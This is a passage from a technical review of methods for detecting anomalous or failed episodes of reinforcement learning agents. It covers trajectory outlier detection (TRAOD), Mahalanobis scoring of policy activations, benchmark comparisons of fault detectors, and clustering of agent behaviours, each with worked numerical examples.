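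To detect loops, a tester could measure how often the agent switches. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a robot monitor that tracks individual features of a policy's internal activity. One of its measurements is a switching rate, which is high when a feature keeps turning on and off. In one failed episode, the feature for moving downward switched repeatedly in this way. Unlike the rules above, the monitor's alarm has to be trained on labelled failures.

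Common transitions can also be linked to failure. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), which analyses recorded runs of language-model agents, ranks transitions by how often the runs containing them fail. In one collection, runs containing the worst transition failed 90% of the time, 3.66 times the average, which implies an average of about 25%. A tester who knows which episodes failed can use this ranking to find faults that a search for rare transitions would miss.

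### How TRAOD finds outlying segments

A year after TRACLUS, Lee, Han and Li (2008) introduced TRAOD in *Trajectory Outlier Detection* to find unusual stretches within a trajectory. An earlier method had summarised each trajectory by a few features, such as its endpoints and average direction, so a short unusual stretch could go undetected. Their example is Hurricane Charley, which made an unexpected hard right turn in August 2004 and caught many residents of Punta Gorda, Florida, unprepared.

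TRAOD cuts each trajectory into very short segments, often a single recorded step, because a long straight segment could hide a zigzag. It measures distances between segments with the same three components as TRACLUS. For each segment $L$, it counts how many other trajectories are close to it. A trajectory is close if its segments within distance $D$ of $L$ are together at least as long as $L$.

For example, suppose $L$ has length 10 and another trajectory has two segments within distance $D$, with lengths 4 and 5. Their total length is 9, so the trajectory is not close. A third nearby segment of length 2 would bring the total to 11 and make the trajectory close. This requirement prevents a trajectory that only touches the area from counting as a companion.

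If $N$ is the number of trajectories and $c(L)$ the number of close ones, the basic test calls $L$ outlying when

$$c(L) \le (1-p)\,N.$$

With 100 trajectories and $p = 0.95$, the right-hand side is 5, so a segment with at most five close trajectories is outlying. TRACLUS counts neighbouring segments, including those from the same trajectory, while TRAOD counts other trajectories. In the hovering example, TRAOD therefore does not count the 19 near-copies. If no other episode comes close to the loop, the count is zero and TRAOD flags the loop.

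### The density correction

The basic test has a bias that Lee and colleagues wanted to remove. In a crowded region even an odd segment has many trajectories nearby, and in a sparse region even an ordinary one has few. They define the density $\rho(L)$ as the number of segments within distance $\sigma$ of $L$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the distances between all pairs of segments. If $\bar\rho$ is the average density, the corrected test is

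$$c(L)\cdot\frac{\bar\rho}{\rho(L)} \le (1-p)\,N,$$

with both sides rounded to whole numbers.

Suppose the average density in the earlier example of 100 trajectories is 200. A segment in a crowded region has eight close trajectories and a density of 400. The basic test classifies it as normal because eight is more than five. The correction halves the count to four, so TRAOD now classifies the segment as outlying. Another segment, in a sparse region, has four close trajectories and a density of 100. The basic test classifies it as outlying, but the correction doubles its count to eight, so TRAOD now classifies it as normal.

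The second case is useful for agents because it can keep a rare but consistent behaviour mode from being flagged as anomalous. However, the correction has no upper limit. If the density is only 10, it multiplies the count by 20, so a single close trajectory counts as 20 and the segment easily passes as normal. Two episodes that fail in the same remote part of latent space could therefore cause each other to be classed as normal.

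Density also counts segments, not trajectories, so one looping episode can affect its neighbours. Suppose an ordinary segment has eight close trajectories and a density of 200. If a hovering episode adds 400 segments nearby, the density rises to 600. As long as the average stays near 200, the corrected count falls to about 2.7, and TRAOD flags the ordinary segment because of the hovering episode. Counting trajectories in the density as well would avoid this, but it would change the algorithm that Lee and colleagues tested.

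### From segments to whole trajectories

A trajectory becomes an outlier when outlying segments make up at least a fraction $F$ of its length:

$$\frac{\text{total length of its outlying segments}}{\text{total length of all its segments}} \ge F.$$

If 30 of a trajectory's 200 units are outlying, the fraction is 0.15, so the trajectory is an outlier with a threshold of $F = 0.1$ but not with $F = 0.2$. Lee and colleagues suggest 0.2 when trajectories average fewer than 100 points and 0.1 when they average more than 1,000. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a similar but stricter rule, counting a training trajectory as an outlier if half of its states are outliers.

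Such rules suit failures that take up much of an episode, like hovering, but can miss brief mistakes. In one Mountain Car test, changing three actions at the start of a 64-step episode improved the result. Those three steps are under 5% of the episode, so even if TRAOD had flagged them all, the episode would probably have stayed below $F = 0.1$. A tester looking for such mistakes should inspect the outlying segments directly, or flag an episode when it has several in a row.

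To avoid comparing every pair of short segments, TRAOD first cuts the trajectories into longer segments with the same method as TRACLUS. For each pair of longer segments, it calculates the smallest and largest possible distances between the short segments inside them. It skips the pair if the smallest distance exceeds $D$, and counts all the short segments as close, without measuring them, if the largest is within $D$. On four data sets, this ruled out 64–88% of the comparisons between longer segments, 0.1–1.8% of them wrongly, and made the program 27 to 74 times faster.

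### Hurricanes, elk and deer again

Lee and colleagues tested TRAOD on 221 Atlantic hurricanes from 1990 to 2006. They gave the angle distance five times the weight of the other two components to emphasize changes of direction. With $D = 85$, $p = 0.95$ and $F = 0.2$, TRAOD found 13 outliers. Some had moved in a completely different direction from the hurricanes around them, and others had crossed an area with almost no other tracks.

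In the elk data, TRAOD found three outliers among 33 trajectories, all with outlying segments in sparse areas at the edges of the animals' range. It also found three among 32 deer, with outlying segments concentrated in a few regions where only one or two deer had wandered. Lee and colleagues note that TRACLUS had found no clusters in any of these regions, and describe the result as almost the complement of the earlier clustering.

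This agreement is reassuring but not very strong evidence. TRACLUS had found only two clusters in the deer data, so outliers could fall on most of the map. The two algorithms also share a distance function, which makes some agreement likely. The researchers judged the results by looking at maps, as with TRACLUS, and had no independent record of which animals or hurricanes were truly abnormal.

### When a small change in D changes the answer

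The hurricane result depended heavily on $D$. At $D = 83$ there were 19 outliers, and at $D = 87$ there were 10. A change of less than 3% in the setting therefore added six outliers to the original 13 or removed three. The deer data show the same thing over a wider range, with $p = 0.95$:

| D | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 90 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlying segments | 662 | 546 | 404 | 307 | 228 | 146 | 87 |
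| Outlier trajectories | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The number of outlier trajectories looks fairly stable, but the number of outlying segments falls by 87% across the table. The fraction $F$ doesn't reflect most of this change. Reporting "three outliers" at both $D = 70$ and $D = 80$ would make the results seem the same, although there are nearly 80% more outlying segments at $D = 70$.

Lee and colleagues write that no value of $D$ is universally correct, even for a single data set and purpose, and advise users to try several and check the results. The number of outliers therefore depends largely on the settings the user chooses. A report that TRAOD found 13 anomalous hurricanes means little without those settings, and the same would be true of a count of anomalous episodes.

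The order in which trajectories become outliers is more informative than their number at one setting. Raising $D$ can only add close trajectories, and the density correction does not depend on $D$. So, apart from occasional errors in the faster version, the 10 hurricanes that TRAOD flagged at $D = 87$ must be among the 13 at 85, and those 13 among the 19 at 83. A tester can therefore rank trajectories by the largest $D$ at which each is still an outlier, without choosing one value of $D$ first, and check them in that order as time allows. The ranking still depends on $p$, $F$ and the weights.

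Changing $p$ has a different effect because the test compares whole numbers of trajectories. For the 32 deer, every value from 0.93 to 0.96 gave 307 outlying segments, and every value from 0.97 to 0.99 gave 84. With so few trajectories, a small change to $p$ matters only if it changes the whole number used in the test. With many trajectories, the problem is that $p$ is a proportion, so the number of close trajectories it allows grows with the dataset. Lee and colleagues suggest 0.99 for about a million trajectories, which would let a segment count as outlying with as many as 10,000 close trajectories. For a large log of episodes, a fixed limit on close trajectories may be more sensible.

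### What would change for an agent

No published study appears to have applied TRAOD to an agent's latent trajectories, so its usefulness there can only be inferred from its use on hurricane and animal tracks. The calculations work in any number of dimensions, but latent coordinates have no natural unit, so a value of $D$ chosen for one policy or PaCMAP embedding does not transfer to another.

TRAOD also ignores time and uses length to measure how much of a trajectory is outlying. If an agent freezes, its latent vector may stop changing, so the frozen steps add almost no length. A policy that stops a car permanently could therefore escape detection, even if the car stands still for 900 of 1,000 steps in a place no other episode visits. Weighting segments by their number of steps instead of their length would be an easy fix.

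Fontes and Bogorny (2013), in *Discovering Semantic Spatial and Spatio-Temporal Outliers from Moving Object Trajectories*, ran TRAOD independently and found further reasons for caution. On one set of GPS tracks, it flagged one trajectory at $D = 82$ and three at $D = 50$. On 66 walks between busy areas of Amsterdam, recorded by schoolchildren playing a game, it flagged 36 with $D = 82$, $p = 0.95$ and $F = 0.2$. That is more than half of the walks, too many for the outlier label to identify unusual behaviour.

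A likely reason is that the children were walking between different places. The 66 walks covered six combinations of start and destination, with 5 to 20 walks each, so even a normal walk had few others like it. The same could happen with an agent whose episodes start in very different states.

Fontes and Bogorny's own method compares only walks with the same start and destination, and flags a walk only if at least one other walk between those places follows a well-used path throughout. With one choice of settings, it found 28 outliers. It flagged none of the five walks on one route because they had no standard path. This method is sensitive to its settings too. When Fontes and Bogorny raised the distance at which two walks count as sharing a path from 50 to 80 metres, the number of outliers fell from 28 to 14.

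For an agent, clusters could serve as the start and destination. The tester would collect every stretch that leads from one behaviour mode to another and look for unusual ones, which would at least compare the agent with itself in similar situations. The unusual stretches would not necessarily be bad. Of the 28 unusual walks in Amsterdam, 14 were quicker than the average walk on the standard path.

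## Scoring single states by their distance from normal activations

TRACLUS and TRAOD compare stretches of recorded episodes with one another, so a tester normally runs them after the episodes end. A detector that scores each activation vector on its own can raise an alarm while the agent is still acting. It models normal activations, usually as one or more Gaussian groups (bell-shaped clouds of points), and scores a new vector by its distance from the nearest group.

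### Distance in units of normal variation

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance. Let $\mu$ be the mean of a group and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. The squared distance of a latent vector $z$ from the group is

$$d^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu).$$

Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A vector offset from the mean by (4, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $16/4 = 4$. One offset by (2, 2) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $4/4 + 4/0.25 = 17$, although its Euclidean distance from the mean is smaller (2.8 against 4). It is more anomalous because its second coordinate differs from the mean by 2, and that coordinate rarely differs by more than 1.

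Directions with little variance therefore count the most, so a deviation that PCA would discard can get a very high score when the distance is computed on the original activations. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) attributes the method's success on neural classifiers to information that is not useful for classification. By analogy, a high score for an agent may reflect a difference that has no effect on its action.

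A unit whose activation never changes has zero variance, which leaves $\Sigma$ without an inverse. A common fix is to add a small constant $\lambda$ to every variance. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a unit that normally outputs 0 but now outputs 0.5 adds $0.25/0.01 = 25$ to the score. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it adds 2.5, so the tester should check how much the ranking depends on $\lambda$.

### From a distance to a false-alarm rate

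If normal activations follow a Gaussian distribution in $k$ dimensions, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, so the tester can choose a false-alarm rate and look up the threshold. In two dimensions, the share of normal vectors with a squared distance above $c$ is $e^{-c/2}$, so a threshold of 5.99 flags 5% of them. The vector offset by (2, 2) is flagged, and only about one normal vector in 4,900 lies that far out. The vector offset by (4, 0) falls below the threshold because 13.5% of normal vectors lie at least as far out.

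This rate applies to each time step. In a 200-step episode, a 5% rate produces ten false alarms on average. If the steps were independent, keeping false alarms to 5% of episodes would require a rate of about 0.026% per step, or a threshold of 16.5. The vector with a score of 17 would still only just trigger an alarm. In practice, consecutive steps resemble each other and false alarms come in bunches, so this threshold is probably stricter than necessary. (The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how rare anomalies are.)

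The calculation fails when normal activations are not Gaussian, and it fails worst at strict thresholds. Suppose 90% of normal vectors have a variance of 1 in each of two dimensions, and the other 10%, from an unusual but harmless manoeuvre, have a variance of 9 around the same mean. A single Gaussian fitted to all of them has a variance of 1.8 in each dimension. The threshold meant to flag 5% of normal vectors then flags 5.9%, but the threshold meant to flag 0.1% flags 2.5%, which is 25 times too many. Nearly all these false alarms come from the manoeuvre, where a quarter of the steps exceed the stricter threshold.

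Conformal methods avoid the Gaussian assumption by comparing a new score with the scores of known normal cases. If 3 of 99 normal scores are at least as high as the new one, its p-value is $(3+1)/(99+1) = 0.04$. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* explains that such p-values are valid if the data are exchangeable, meaning roughly that their order carries no information. The time steps of an episode are not exchangeable, but separate episodes with independently drawn starts can be. A tester could therefore give each episode one score, such as its highest distance, and compare a new episode's score with those of 99 normal episodes. The smallest possible p-value would be 0.01, so certifying a lower false-alarm rate would require more normal episodes.

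### One Gaussian per action

Zhang and colleagues adapted Mahalanobis scoring to reinforcement learning. Their framework, which its latest version, *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls MDX, groups the policy network's activations by action and fits a separate Gaussian to each group. If $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ describe the group for action $c$, the distance to the nearest group is

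$$M(z) = \min_c\;(z-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c).$$

Fitting a separate Gaussian to each group of activations prevents vectors that lie between the groups from being scored as normal. Suppose a single coordinate averages −3 when the agent pushes left and 3 when it pushes right, with a variance of 0.25 in both groups. One Gaussian fitted to all the activations has a mean of 0, so it gives a vector at 0 the lowest possible score, although the policy never produces such a vector. With one Gaussian per action, the same vector scores 36.

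Actions only roughly match behaviour modes, though. A Mountain Car agent pushes right both when it climbs directly from the middle of the valley and when it takes a run-up from high on the left slope. One Gaussian has to cover both behaviours, so an activation halfway between them may look normal. A policy with continuous actions has no discrete actions by which to group activations. In both cases, a tester could fit the Gaussians to clusters of activations instead.

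Each group also needs enough data. The chi-squared threshold assumes that the mean and covariance are known exactly, but the tester has to estimate them, and a 64-dimensional covariance matrix has 2,080 distinct entries. With 200 independent vectors, the average squared distance of a new normal vector is about 96, while the 5% threshold is 83.7, so most normal vectors would be flagged as anomalous. With 20,000 vectors, the average falls to 64.2, close to the 64 expected when the mean and covariance are known. Actions that the agent seldom takes have the smallest groups, so false alarms will concentrate on the rare responses a tester wants to study.

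### Reference data that already contain anomalies

A recording of "normal" behaviour may include some failures, and these can inflate the variance enough that the detector misses them. For example, nine normal values spaced evenly from −2 to 2 and three contaminated values at 20 together have a mean of 5 and a variance of 76.25. Each contaminated value has a squared distance of $15^2/76.25 \approx 2.95$, below the one-dimensional 5% threshold of 3.84, so the detector would pass it as normal.

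Zhang and colleagues' robust version uses the minimum covariance determinant, which looks for the most compact subset of the data and estimates the mean and covariance from it. In the example, that subset is the nine normal values, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.67. The contaminated values now have a squared distance of 240. This works only while the failures are a minority of the data and are either more scattered than the normal behaviour or at least far from it. If the agent usually fails in the same way, the failures will form the compact subset.

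### Tests on Atari games

Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of abnormal state on Atari games. Random outliers contain noise, adversarial states contain small changes designed to mislead the network, and out-of-distribution states come from situations the agent did not train on. The latest version of the paper adds classical control tasks, driving scenarios and a conformal variant that does not assume a Gaussian distribution. It also covers detection during training, which is harder because the activations shift as the network learns, so the reference must be updated.

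On the driving game Enduro, the 2021 version reports an accuracy of 99.4% for the ordinary distance and 95.9% for the robust one, on a test set with equal numbers of normal and abnormal states. Both are good results, but the first does not fit the nominal 5% false-alarm rate, which would limit accuracy to 97.5%. For an accuracy of 99.4%, at most 1.2% of the normal states can have set off an alarm.

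Scoring each vector by its distance to the nearest of several groups may explain part of this gap. A normal vector raises an alarm only if it is far from every group, so overlapping groups push the false-alarm rate below its nominal value. The robust version fits the most compact part of the normal data, so its lower accuracy could mean that it flagged more spread-out normal data as anomalous. Whatever the cause, a tester should measure the false-alarm rate on held-out normal episodes instead of relying on the chi-squared value.

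In *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022) criticised this approach for judging each observation separately, as traditional anomaly detectors do. They also considered its adversary unrealistic. The first objection matters more for finding odd behaviour, because an agent's decisions unfold over time.

### Normal states in an abnormal order

Suppose a lander normally tilts slightly left for three steps and then slightly right for three (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1). A faulty controller might instead alternate at every step (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1), changing direction five times rather than once. A detector that scores each value separately gives both sequences the same set of scores, because they contain the same six values.

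The same limitation applies to a policy that sometimes samples an unlikely action. Its activation depends on the state and not on the action drawn, so if the state is ordinary, the score is ordinary too. (Measuring the distance to the group for the action taken, instead of the nearest group, would help here.)

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) measured how much a detector gains by taking time into account. They trained a Lunar Lander policy that averaged about 230 points, fitted eight detectors to 30 normal episodes and then introduced nine kinds of fault, each in 20 episodes. The faults began at step 166 of episodes limited to 500 steps. The benchmark's Mahalanobis detector scores recorded states or transitions, not activations, so the results are stronger evidence about single-step scoring in general than about MDX.

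| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Mean steps to first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition model | Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Window features | Statistics of a run of recent steps | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | How rare the current data point is | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Mahalanobis | Distance from the normal mean | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
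| Cumulative sum | Small excesses added up over time | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

AUROC is the chance that a step after the fault scores higher than a step from the same part of a normal episode, so guessing gives 0.5. The false-alarm column is the share of normal steps that trigger an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps. The final column is based on each detector's own threshold, and an episode with no alarm counts as 334 steps.

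Comparing the same parts of episodes matters because some scores rise towards the end of a normal landing. On episodes without faults, the Mahalanobis detector separated later steps from earlier ones with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.68. The AUROC of another detector, which measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories diverge, fell from 0.901 to 0.539 when Mittag and colleagues compared the same parts of episodes. Comparing the end of a faulty episode with its own beginning can therefore make a detector that performs close to chance look accurate.

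The Mahalanobis detector's scores varied widely around their average, depending on the fault. When the observed values jumped to a new range, it scored 0.981 and raised the alarm immediately. When an engine command became stuck, it scored 0.889 and took 32 steps on average to raise the alarm. Both faults put the lander, or at least its recorded observations, into unfamiliar states. Delayed observations do not, because each one records a state the lander passed through a few steps earlier. No detector did well on this fault, and the best scored 0.697.

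### Scoring transitions and windows

A transition detector learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, and uses the prediction error as its score. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, applied this idea to reinforcement learning agents. The version in Mittag and colleagues' benchmark draws several predictions from each of several neural networks and takes the smallest squared error as the score, so a high score means that none of the predictions was close.

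In Mountain Car, for example, a car at position −0.5 with velocity 0.02 that pushes right should next be at about −0.479. If the sensor freezes and reports −0.5 again, that state is normal, but the reported position differs from the prediction by 0.021, about the distance the car should have moved in that step.

A steady delay is harder to detect. After the first jump backwards, each reported state still follows from the previous one, but through an action the car took several steps earlier. A discrepancy appears only when the current action differs from that earlier one, and even swapping a full push left for a full push right changes the predicted velocity by just 0.002. The same problem probably helps explain the low score on Lunar Lander. Mittag and colleagues also added the delay to finished recordings, so the lander never flew on old information. A real delay might make it fly badly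 enough to trigger other detectors.

The transition model ranked steps best overall but was the slowest of the eight detectors to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data, which prevents nearly all false alarms but delays real ones. When Mittag and colleagues multiplied every change in the lander's state by 2.2, the model scored 0.927 but took 297 of the 334 available steps to raise an alarm. Window features scored 0.899 on the same fault and took 27 steps. With a multiplier of only 1.15, the transition model's score fell to 0.608, so it would mostly miss small changes in the physics.

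Window features include averages, slopes and autocorrelations over recent steps. They would separate the two tilting sequences above, because successive values in the faulty one always have opposite signs. But they scored only 0.533 on delayed observations. Adding up small excesses over time, which also gives a detector some memory, did no better than chance on average.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* that detectors of changed transitions cannot identify unfamiliar states as the cause of a problem. They distinguish between an agent reaching a state it rarely encountered in training and an environment whose rules have changed. To detect both, they train a network to reconstruct transitions and calibrate its reconstruction error with a conformal method.

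Simple statistics can also work well. Nasvytis and colleagues' detector DEXTER extracts hundreds of time-series features from the observations. Aljaafari, Kanade and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced them with two, the mean over an episode and a measure of similarity to a summary of the training data. They report accuracy about 5 percentage points higher than strong baselines, with 600 times less computation. The mean doesn't depend on the order of an episode's steps, so this success may indicate that the standard tests contain few anomalies that affect only the order. The mean is also less suited to early alarms, because it needs a good part of the episode.

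### Online alarms and clusters of segments

Scoring a single step takes little enough computation that the score can influence what happens next. With 64 activations, each group requires only a stored mean and matrix and about 4,000 multiplications per step. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) uses the distance to switch between a reinforcement learning controller and another controller. Its latent space comes from a separately trained representation of the physical observations, not from the policy. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) applies the same formula at each time step to a rice-scooping robot whose policy was not trained with reinforcement learning. The formula's input is 1,056 numbers that encode the robot's camera images and pose.

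Segment clustering has no comparable record of measured error rates on agents. But the error rates for single-step scoring come mostly from tests with noise, altered inputs and broken equipment. None of the nine Lunar Lander faults was a poor decision by a policy whose sensors, engines and physics worked normally. In the Mountain Car study, episode T4 began in the same cluster as a successful direct climb and then turned back. Every state along the way may have been ordinary, and if so, a Mahalanobis detector would not have flagged any of them. Comparing segments and what followed them at least drew attention to the episode.

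## Other ways to cluster an agent's trajectories

Besides pieces of latent trajectories, researchers have clustered whole episodes, learned codes for short stretches of behaviour, the policies that might have produced each episode, and single time steps together with what follows them. They tested most of these methods on harder tasks than Mountain Car, and in two cases they knew the correct groups in advance. But all these methods use only states and actions, not the tested policy's activations, and only one includes a rule for flagging unfamiliar trajectories.

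### Whole episodes as sequences of states

Two episodes can follow the same course at different speeds, so comparing them step by step exaggerates the difference. Dynamic time warping (DTW) lets one step in an episode match several steps in the other, as long as the matches stay in order. For episodes $a$ and $b$, let $D(i,j)$ be the lowest total cost of matching the first $i$ points of $a$ with the first $j$ points of $b$. Then

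$$D(i,j) = \|a_i - b_j\| + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

Suppose one car passes through positions 0, 1 and 3, while another waits for a step and then moves more gradually, through 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Filling in $D$ from the top left gives this table, with the first car's positions down the side:

| | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
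| **3** | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom-right entry, 1, is the DTW distance. The wait adds nothing to the distance because the first car's 0 matches both of the second car's zeros. The whole distance comes from position 2, which the first car skips.

This tolerance can hide an anomaly. If the second car waited for 100 steps, the distance would still be 1. Including velocity in the state helps if the second car stops where the first car was moving, because their velocities then differ at every step of the pause.

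Hierarchical clustering uses these distances to group episodes. It starts with each episode in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, stopping when the closest two are farther apart than a threshold the tester has chosen. An episode that joins the others only at a large distance is a candidate anomaly.

He et al. set the stopping distance at 10%, 20% or 30% of the distance of the last merge. One extreme episode can distort this stopping distance. Suppose four episodes lie at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, and the distance between two clusters is the gap between their nearest members. The last merge happens at 9, so a 20% setting gives a stopping distance of 1.8 and leaves two clusters. A fifth episode at 100 raises the last merge to 89 and the stopping distance to 17.8. The new episode stays alone, as it should, but the other four now form one cluster. Ranking the episodes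 by the distance at which each first joins another avoids this problem.

### From thousands of faulty starts to a few patterns

He and colleagues used this clustering to summarise the starts from which a challenger policy got a higher return than the agent. Their tool, Delta, searches for such starts in a loop:

1. Pick a known start, favouring those with high priority, and change it slightly.
2. Run the agent and the challenger from the new start. If the challenger gets a higher return, record a fault.
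3. Keep the new start for later rounds if the agent reached unusually novel states, the challenger did better, or the two policies' paths overlapped unusually little.

The priority is a weighted sum of scores for novelty, the challenger's advantage and the lack of overlap. To measure novelty, Delta trains one network to predict the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The prediction error is small near states the first network has trained on and large elsewhere, so it could also serve as a simple detector of rare states. The advantage score is $e$ raised to the difference in returns. In Mountain Car, reaching the flag five steps sooner scores about 148 and ten steps sooner about 22,000, so this term can outweigh the other two.

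The researchers compared Delta with CureFuzz, MDPFuzz and GMT, three existing tools for finding failures. They gave each the same challenger and two hours per search. The tasks were Mountain Car, Cart Pole, Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum), Hopper (a one-legged robot) and Walker2D. The last three columns give the number of clusters of the agent's faulty episodes at each stopping distance.

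| Task | Faulty starts, Delta | Faulty starts, best other tool | Patterns at 10% | At 20% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 106 | 72 | 100 | 25 | 4 |
| Mountain Car | 3,752 | 1,959 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Acrobot | 5,450 | 3,869 | 279 | 131 | 55 |
| Hopper | 1,739 | 1,261 | 1,030 | 94 | 57 |
| Walker2D | 1,543 | 1,150 | 1,506 | 1,111 | 445 |

Averaged over the five tasks, Delta found 50.2% more faulty starts than the best alternative. This isn't very surprising, since the other tools search for crashes and don't use the challenger's advantage as a guide. In Mountain Car, Delta found nearly twice as many faulty starts, but they covered only 19% more cells in the grid of starting states, so many of the extra starts were close to others.

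The three or four Mountain Car patterns are easy to inspect. In Walker2D, however, the strictest threshold produces nearly as many clusters as there are faulty episodes, so we learn almost nothing about an episode from its being alone in a cluster. Even at the 30% threshold, clusters average only about 3.5 episodes. He et al. attribute the contrast to Mountain Car's small state and action spaces. DTW may add to the contrast because it sums differences over episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so many small differences can make two similar walks look far apart.

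All the clustered episodes were already known to be faulty, so the experiment doesn't show that DTW can separate faulty episodes from normal ones. Testing that would require clustering both kinds together and checking whether the faulty ones join late. This would take considerable computation, because the 3,752 Mountain Car episodes alone make about 7 million pairs, and DTW needs a table of 16,900 entries for each pair of 130-step episodes.

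### Learned summaries of whole episodes

A neural network can learn to summarise each episode as one vector, and these vectors can be compared instead of the states. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) does this to separate recordings of experts with different goals before inferring each expert's reward.

The encoder reads an episode's full sequence of states and actions. During training, it processes each episode twice with different units randomly switched off, and learns to make the two resulting vectors similar to each other and different from those of other episodes. It also learns to place short segments near the episode they came from. The method then links each episode to its nearest neighbours in a graph and finds well-connected groups, so nobody has to choose the number of clusters in advance.

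Mone and colleagues trained three or six policies with different goals on each of five simulated robots, and recorded 100 episodes from each policy. They scored the clusters by normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 1 when the clusters match the true groups exactly and 0 when they are unrelated:

$$\mathrm{NMI}(C,L) = \frac{2\,I(C,L)}{H(C)+H(L)}.$$

Here $C$ is the clustering, $L$ the true labels, $I$ the information they share and $H$ the entropy of each. On Reacher, a two-jointed arm that reaches for one of six targets, the graph method scored 0.01 on the original trajectories and 0.84 with the encoder. On a walking robot, the encoder raised the score from 0.50 to 0.78. On two other robots, the graph method scored 1.00 without the encoder.

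The NMI of 0.84 on Reacher probably falls short of 1 because the clusters captured real differences that the labels left out. The arm can reach each of the six targets with its elbow bent either way, and the method separated the two, so it found 12 clusters instead of six. A clustering that makes no mistakes but splits each of six equal groups into two equal halves has an NMI of $2\ln 6/(\ln 12 + \ln 6) \approx 0.84$.

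This method also has an explicit rule for unfamiliar behaviour. When new episodes arrive, Mone and colleagues retrain the encoder on old and new episodes together, while discouraging changes to the old episodes' embeddings. They cluster the old episodes again and give each cluster a centre and a radius. A new episode outside every cluster's radius becomes a "novel candidate", and they then cluster the candidates separately.

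To test this, they left out some behaviours at first and added them later. The method found the right number of behaviours on Reacher and Pusher (an arm that pushes a cylinder) but split some into too many clusters on the other three robots. Each addition was a whole new behaviour with many similar episodes, which is easier to find than one strange episode among hundreds. The researchers report how good the final clusters were, but not how often a familiar episode became a candidate by mistake.

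### Learned codes for stretches of behaviour

A single vector per episode does not show when the agent did something unusual. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) instead assigns a code to every time step, based on the states and actions up to that point.

The encoder turns the recent sequence into a vector and replaces it with the nearest entry in a learned list of 16 or 128 code vectors. A decoder then predicts the following states from the codes, so the codes must contain information about what the agent is doing. The same behaviour can receive different codes if the histories differ slightly, so the method then groups the codes.

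One method builds a graph with one node per code and links codes that often follow each other or resemble each other. Spectral clustering then divides the graph by running k-means on the eigenvectors of $L = D - S$ that have the smallest nonzero eigenvalues, where $S$ holds the similarities between codes and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each code's total similarity to the others.

For example, suppose four codes form a chain with similarities of 1, 0.1 and 1 between neighbours. The eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. The biggest gap comes after the second, which indicates two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.095 is roughly (0.52, 0.48, −0.48, −0.52). Its signs put the first two codes in one cluster and the last two in the other, splitting the chain where the similarity is 0.1.

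There is a problem with the published formula for the links, which is

$$w_{ij} = \operatorname{Count}(c_i \to c_j) + \lambda\|c_i - c_j\|^2.$$

The second term is supposed to keep similar codes together, but it grows with distance. With $\lambda = 0.4$, two codes 0.1 apart get an extra 0.004 and two codes 2 apart get an extra 1.6, so the formula makes codes that differ more likely to be grouped. This may be only a misprint, which someone could check in the public code. An implementation based on the paper would need a term that shrinks with distance.

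Rishav and colleagues applied the method to HalfCheetah (a two-legged running robot), the Atari game Seaquest and a small grid world with lava. They found 10 clusters in HalfCheetah, 10 in Seaquest and 12 in the grid world. They looked at examples and gave the clusters names such as "leaping forward", "filling oxygen" and "crossing lava". The recordings came from partly trained agents, which helps explain why five of the 12 grid-world clusters are kinds of exploration.

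The evidence that these clusters match behaviours is mostly visual. The researchers adjusted $\lambda$ until people could interpret the clusters, so we would expect the final clusters to look interpretable. They had no independent labels to compare the clusters with. They also found some clusters hard to verify by eye, including the grid-world cluster they named "stuck at obstacle/wall".

That is one of several named clusters that show failures, along with "agent killed" in Seaquest and "falling with recovery" in HalfCheetah. As with the emulator bug in Breakout, a tester would find these by inspecting the clusters, not by looking for isolated points.

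In the last step of their method, Rishav and colleagues train a model for each cluster to imitate its actions, then attribute a new action to the cluster whose model predicts it most closely. The smallest prediction error could also serve as an anomaly score, although they did not test this. Suppose two models predict pushes of 0.8 and −0.5. An action of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 under the first model and clearly belongs to that cluster. An action of 0.2 has squared errors of 0.36 and 0.49, so the method still attributes it to the first cluster, even though neither model predicts it well.

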